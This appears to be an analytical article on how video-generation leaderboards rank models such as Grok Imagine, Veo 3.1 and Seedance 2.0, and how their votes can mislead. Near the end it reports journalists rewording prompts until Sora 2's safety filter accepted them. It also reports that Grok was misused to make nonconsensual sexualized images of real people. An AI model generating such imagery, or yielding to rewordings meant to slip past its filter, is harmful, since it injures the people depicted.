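The two sites ranked the new leaders differently, and sound again seems to be part of the reason. In June, HappyHorse-1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking without sound, but the two were level in the ranking with sound. On Arena, where voters can hear the clips, Seedance 2.0 led HappyHorse-1.0 by 22 points in May, with a margin of error of 13. Grok Imagine had also done better against Veo 3.1 when voters judged only the picture.

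### Grok Imagine Video 1.5

xAI regained first place in image-to-video on Arena around the start of June, with a different model. Arena's post, which survives as a copy on the website traeai, put Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ahead of Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse, and 52 points above its predecessor. Voters should therefore prefer version 1.5 to version 1.0 in about 57 of 100 battles.

Only version 1.5 holds this first place. The two versions are easy to confuse because the leaderboards list the older one as "Grok Imagine Video" or "grok-imagine-video", with no version number.

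Artificial Analysis' voters did not agree that version 1.5 was the best. In August it was fourth in the site's image-to-video ranking with sound, 80 points behind Seedance 2.0, and fourth without sound, only 9 points behind. Sound can't explain the disagreement between the sites this time, since Arena's voters could hear the clips too. The sites may have differed because they used different pictures and prompts, or because Arena's early score was too high, as its post concerned a preview version that had only just entered the ranking.

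Later votes on Arena make the second explanation more plausible. On 1 December version 1.5 was 11th in image-to-video at 1,453, while Seedance 2.0 was seventh at 1,479. Version 1.5 had fallen 26 points behind a model it had beaten in June, and its lead over version 1.0 had shrunk from 52 points to 43. However, the December entry no longer has "preview" in its name, so xAI may have changed the model in between.

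In text-to-video, version 1.5 was fifth on Arena on 1 December, 147 points above version 1.0. That suggests a 70 percent win rate against it and a much bigger improvement than in image-to-video. But Arena's changelog lists only one version 1.5 entry for text-to-video, dated 5 September, and its name ends in "agent". The text-to-video and image-to-video rankings may therefore contain different forms of the model.

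### The leaders in late 2026

Google led both Arena rankings on 1 December with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash rather than a version of Veo. Google introduced the first Gemini Omni Flash at its annual developer conference on 19 May, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*. Arena added it to the text-to-video ranking on 11 June, and by December Gemini Omni models held the top three places there.

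| Model | Text-to-video | Image-to-video | Median cost of a text-to-video clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1st, 1,541 | 1st, 1,510 | $0.70 |
| Kling 4.0 | 4th, 1,505 | 2nd, 1,498 | $1.54 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 5th, 1,487 | 11th, 1,453 | $0.96 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 7th, 1,480 | 7th, 1,479 | $1.66 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 13th, 1,428 | 13th, 1,443 | $1.40 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 14th, 1,368 | not in the top 15 | $0.80 |
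| Veo 3.1 | 15th, 1,364 | not in the top 15 | $3.20 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, 720p | below 15th, 1,340 | 15th, 1,410 | $0.56 |

All three models compared in January are now far behind the leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which should beat Grok Imagine 1.0 in about 76 of 100 text-to-video battles and 64 of 100 image-to-video battles. The older models have kept their order, though. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro still rank above Grok Imagine 1.0 in text-to-video, and no version of Veo 3.1 ranks above it in image-to-video.

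Grok Imagine 1.0 also kept some of its price advantage. Among the models with cost data, no cheaper one scored higher in either task. However, the price gap to a higher-rated model is now small. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs 14 cents more per clip and is much more popular with voters.

In October, seven models were nearly tied for first place in image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis. MiniMax H3 led with 1,140 ± 16 points, but Seedance 2.0, in seventh place, was 19 points behind, within the margin of error of about 24. FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, Wan 3.0 and MiniMax H3 Max ranked between them. Veo 3.1 was 13th. In image-to-video without sound, Gemini Omni Flash led with 1,368 points, 12 more than MiniMax H3.

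### Why scores change when the model stays the same

In Arena's text-to-video ranking, Grok Imagine fell from sixth on 6 March to eighth on 12 May after Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 entered above it. Its score barely changed, going from 1,358 to 1,357.

New rivals can also change a model's score, because the score is a single number that summarizes results against every opponent. Suppose a model has 1,350 points and wins 64 percent of its votes against an older rival with 1,250. Against a new rival with 1,500 points, the formula predicts that it will win 30 percent of votes, but it wins only 25 percent, perhaps because the new rival is especially good at something the model does badly. If both pairings have equal weight and the rivals' scores stay fixed, the model's best-fit score drops by about 18 points, even though its results against the older rival haven't changed.

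Something like this may have happened to Grok Imagine 1.0. Its text-to-video score on Arena fell from 1,357 in May to 1,340 in December, and Wan 2.6 fell by 16 points. The whole scale did not shift, since Seedance 1.5 Pro lost only 1 point and Sora 2 Pro stayed at 1,368. Sora 2 Pro had an advantage because it could no longer generate clips to compete with the newest models after OpenAI shut it down. The December scores alone are not enough to rule out a change in voters or prompts.

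Grok Imagine's image-to-video score had earlier moved in the opposite direction, rising from 1,404 ± 6 on 6 March to 1,420 on 8 April, while its total votes grew from 66,616 to 220,941. The 16-point rise is too large to be ordinary sampling error. The voters and their prompts may explain it, because under the rule Arena announced on 10 March, most of the new votes came from people judging their own requests. The set of rival models was also changing, and the published tables don't separate these effects.

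A site can also move every score at once by changing the reference point. In August, Artificial Analysis fixed Seedance 1.5 pro at 1,000 on its image-to-video scale for clips with sound. By October it had fixed Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,000 instead. Veo 3.1's score dropped from 1,084 to 1,028 between the two tables, but Kling 3.0 Pro's dropped from 1,072 to 1,000. Veo's lead over Kling therefore grew from 12 points to 28, a change within the margin of error.

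In October, Artificial Analysis announced a new set of prompts for this ranking, which could also shift the scores. If the new set includes more dialogue, for example, models with convincing speech will gain points even if their makers change nothing.

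## What the votes leave out and how they can mislead

Arena and Artificial Analysis rank video generators by human votes because automatic measures are poor at predicting what people like. One common measure, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real footage, so a model can score well even when its clips don't match the prompt. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the metrics that researchers criticize for missing human preferences.

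Automatic measures can also contradict each other. *RigidBench* (2026) tested eight image-to-video models, including Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast, on 100 examples of solid objects in motion. On SSIM, which measures how closely frames match a reference, the small open model Wan 2.2 came first and two versions of Seedance 2.0 came last. The same two versions came first on the accuracy of movement in three dimensions. Arena's voters had ranked Seedance 2.0 first for image-to-video in April, so SSIM alone would have been a poor guide to their preferences.

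One person's choice still predicts another's better than software does. *MSBench* (2026), a November paper on clips with several shots, compared 14 video systems. Excluding ties, its automatic overall score matched a rater's preference 67 percent of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 77 percent of the time.

Hiding the models' names also keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. For the same reason, Arena doesn't count votes from its side-by-side mode, where users choose two named chatbots. But other biases remain. In May 2026 Arena reported that some chatbot votes favoured the answer on the left, and it began correcting for this in four rankings, none of them for video. If a site assigns the sides at random, this bias favours no model, but it pulls the scores closer together.

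### How reliable the votes are

Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, checked a sample of 350 votes from their own image and video site. They set aside 47 because of explicit content or technical faults. Of the other 303, they judged 76.2 percent clearly reasonable, 16.8 percent defensible (the opposite vote would also have been reasonable) and 6.9 percent wrong. The paper combines the first two groups and reports the total, 93.07 percent, as a sign of quality.

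That check is old, and the researchers were reviewing their own site. Most of the video models they ranked made clips of about two seconds, at resolutions well below 720p. Voters may find it harder to choose between two polished clips from 2026.

Occasional wrong votes do little damage if they are random. Suppose a model really wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but 7 percent of voters press the wrong button. The model then appears to win 58.6 percent, and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to about 60. Such mistakes make small differences harder to detect, but they don't change which model is ahead.

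More recent studies have measured how often raters agree. In *MSBench*, all three raters agreed on 63 percent of the 30 pairs they all judged. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports 0.74 on a similar scale, but its raters scored each clip from 1 to 5, and the researchers collected more ratings when the first ones disagreed. That procedure probably raised the agreement, so the higher figure doesn't mean ordinary voters agree as often.

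Viewers can reasonably disagree, which makes a close result hard to interpret. Grok Imagine's near-tie with Veo 3.1 in image-to-video could mean that viewers hardly noticed a difference, or that about half strongly preferred one model's style and the rest strongly preferred the other's. In the second case, the tie would be a poor guide for any individual user.

*TasteRoute* (2026) describes a way to separate quality from taste. Raters first mark each clip as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable on criteria such as readable text and consistent motion, and then rank the clips by personal preference. If a site records only which clip was preferred, its votes don't show whether the loser was faulty or just less appealing.

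Jiang and colleagues also warned that uneven match-ups can bias the scores. They suspected that the video model T2V-Turbo ranked high because it was often paired with weak opponents. Playground V2.5, the top image model, won 58 percent of its votes against PixArt-σ, below the 64 percent predicted from their scores. With around 50 votes on that pair, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so chance could explain the shortfall. The Bradley-Terry model already adjusts for opponents' strength, and Arena now gives rare pairings more weight, so this bias is probably smaller on the 2026 leaderboards.

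### Private testing before release

Companies can enter several unnamed versions of a model on Arena, compare their scores and release the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million chatbot battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The study did not cover video, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

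Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same image-understanding model twice to show how luck can inflate the best of several scores. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the better score benefits from the noise.

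The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes, a typical error in a score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. But versions of a model are rarely identical. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, their scores were 38 points apart, slightly more than the margin of error. Picking the better of the two is a real improvement for Arena's voters, though it may not be for other users.

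Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 by a single point in February, so even a small effect matters. If a company tested two identical versions until each score had an interval of ±9, the better score would be 2 or 3 points too high on average. xAI and Google have not disclosed how many versions they tested on the video leaderboards. Grok Imagine's score held up as new votes came in, so luck probably did not inflate it.

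Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version a company tests and to limit each company to about three at a time. Arena answered that any company may test as many versions as its system can handle, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing and rightly objected that a company can still use private scores to choose which version to release, while the scores of the others stay hidden.

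Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" if a company had tested more than ten models at once, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. Grok Imagine's February scores carried a "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025. This tag applies regardless of how many models a company has tested, but Arena didn't specify how many new votes a model needs to lose it.

The tag is a warning to readers, but it doesn't correct the score. Arena could do that by excluding votes cast before release. It made a similar correction in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of the language model Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

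Frequent testing also gives companies data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues trained a small language model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

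Nobody has shown a similar effect for video, but developers have the opportunity to produce one. Grok Imagine had more than 220,000 votes in image-to-video by early April, so xAI probably received well over 100,000 requests from Arena's users. Artificial Analysis has a different weakness. It draws on a set of 500 or 1,000 prompts, so any developer that logs incoming requests could collect much of the set and train on it.

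### Repeated prompts, careless voters and clues to identity

A person who submits the same prompt hundreds of times can give one model hundreds of wins for a single skill. In July 2025 Arena began limiting how many votes it keeps from the most frequent 0.5 percent of prompts, which removed about 10 percent of all votes. It extended the removal of duplicates to video in January 2026, two weeks before Grok Imagine joined the rankings. For image-to-video, such a filter has to compare the images as well as the text, because many people may type "make it move" with different photographs.

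Careless voters are harder to identify. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, on the grounds that their choices are arbitrary. Artificial Analysis instead screens its evaluators with comparisons that have an agreed answer.

Both methods can also remove people with uncommon tastes. Li and colleagues used a stricter filter when they built a set of human rankings for testing AI judges, discarding any ranking that differed too much from the overall leaderboard. Votes that pass such a filter will agree with the leaderboard whether or not it is right, so they can't be independent evidence for it.

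Voters may also work out which model they are judging. Chatbot users sometimes ask a model for its name, and Arena uses an AI classifier to find and remove those conversations, which account for less than 4 percent of votes. A video generator can't answer such a question, but someone who uses Grok Imagine every day may recognize its voices or visual style. A filter that searches prompts for such questions would miss this.

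### Winning a vote without doing the task

A vote between two clips can produce a winner even if neither shows what the prompt asked for. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), journalists prompted Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3 to generate nine dances, including the Macarena and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians. They did not test Grok Imagine, and xAI opened its API a week after the article was published.

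None of the 36 clips showed the requested dance, although 35 showed someone dancing. Eleven had visible faults, such as clothes that suddenly changed or limbs that dissolved and re-formed. Veo 3.1 got a modern-dance exercise wrong, yet a choreographer called the result "staggeringly lifelike". A voter who didn't know the exercise might well have thought the clip was correct and voted for it.

The journalists ran each prompt once, worded the prompts according to OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, and usually had one person mark each clip. They gave the models no pictures to start from, though pictures might have helped. There are too few results to rank the four models, but 36 failures in 36 attempts are hard to attribute to chance.

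Leaderboard scores can't show a failure that all the models share, because only the difference between two scores has meaning. If every model gets a dance wrong, for example, the ranking can look the same as if they had all got it right.

More specific questions can also produce much larger gaps between models. In *T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), five trained raters compared clips with sound from 50 prompts, judging which clip followed the prompt better and which was more realistic. Veo 3.1 won 89 percent of its comparisons, ahead of Wan 2.6, PixVerse V5.5, Ovi 1.1 and JavisDiT. The study did not include Sora 2 or Grok Imagine in this comparison.

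Veo 3.1 won 76.5 percent of its matchups with Wan 2.6. Arena's March scores predict only 53 percent for this pair, and Artificial Analysis' February scores with sound predict 58 percent. A likely reason for the gap is that Cao and colleagues had rewritten most of their prompts to contain about ten separate requirements each, which gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than a short request does.

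The paper's Elo scores make the difference look even larger. Veo 3.1 leads Wan 2.6 by about 405 points, which would normally mean a win rate of 91 percent. But Cao and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry strengths by 400 instead of the usual 173.72. On Arena's scale, the lead would be about 176 points.

### One score for many abilities

Two models with nearly the same overall score can be good at different things. Cao and colleagues also ran a larger test of 15 systems on 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It included Sora 2, but again not Grok Imagine. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

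| What the judge assessed | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement | 52.5 | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| Movement of people and objects | 67.5 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| Visual style | 81.3 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Speech | 79.4 | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Music | 71.0 | 81.4 | 72.3 |
| Overall average | 70.3 | 69.8 | 67.7 |

Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 were half a point apart overall, but Sora 2 led by about 9 points on speech and 10 on music. Wan 2.6 had the lowest average of the three but by far the best camera movement, so a filmmaker who needs a precise tracking shot could reasonably choose it over the other two.

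These scores need some caution because a Google model judged Google's video generator, and two of the researchers worked on Kling, a competitor that came third. However, the AI judge ranked the five models from the human comparison in the same order as the human raters did. It was less reliable on the realism of sound, where its scores were 1.4 points from the human average on a five-point scale, while two human raters typically differed by about 1 point.

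Grok Imagine's strengths also seem to differ from Veo's, at least in editing. *V2V-Bench* (2026) compared xAI's Grok with Veo 3.1 and Open-Sora 2, an open model unrelated to OpenAI's Sora 2, on editing existing videos. Human raters preferred Grok for keeping the original's content and layout, and rated Veo highly for beauty, smooth motion and image quality. Grok's advantage would matter most to someone replacing a cup without disturbing the rest of the scene, while someone restyling an advertisement might prefer Veo.

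An overall vote has no set weights for different qualities, because each voter decides privately how much a strange hand or a badly timed sound should count. *WorldReasonBench* uses fixed weights of 40 percent for reasoning, 30 percent for consistency over time and 30 percent for appearance. Readers who disagree with those weights can recalculate the result with their own, which they can't do with a vote.

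### Failed requests, costs and safeguards

Voters can compare only finished clips, so a model that often fails to produce one may still rank high. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) shows this effect in nine AI systems that, unlike Grok Imagine or Veo, make videos by writing code. Its human ranking almost matched an AI judge's ranking of the finished videos. When the researchers scored every missing video as zero, one system fell from fourth to seventh and another rose from ninth to sixth.

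Video generators fail in this way too, sometimes because of their safety filters. The Markup had to reword three of its nine prompts before Sora 2 accepted them. In one, it changed "politician in a suit" to "man in a suit". If a voting site drops comparisons in which one model refuses, refusals don't lower that model's score, even though they matter to a user with a deadline.

Voters also don't see what each clip cost or how long it took to generate, so Grok Imagine's low price, one of its main advantages in January, had no effect on its rank.

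The scores also don't measure safeguards against misuse. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, X users used Grok in late 2025 to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Several countries opened investigations or imposed bans. Reuters reported that the abuse continued after xAI promised to address it. Grok Imagine reached first place on the video leaderboards within weeks of these events.

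A preference vote can't measure this kind of harm, because it records the opinion of the person who requested or watched the clip, and the harm falls on the person shown in it. Voting sites do receive requests for sexual content. When Jiang and colleagues prepared their data for publication, a safety filter removed about 2,600 of 4,300 votes on generated images, and 86 percent of those removals were for sexual content. If such a request used a real person's likeness, a model that complied could have won the vote against one that protected that person by refusing.
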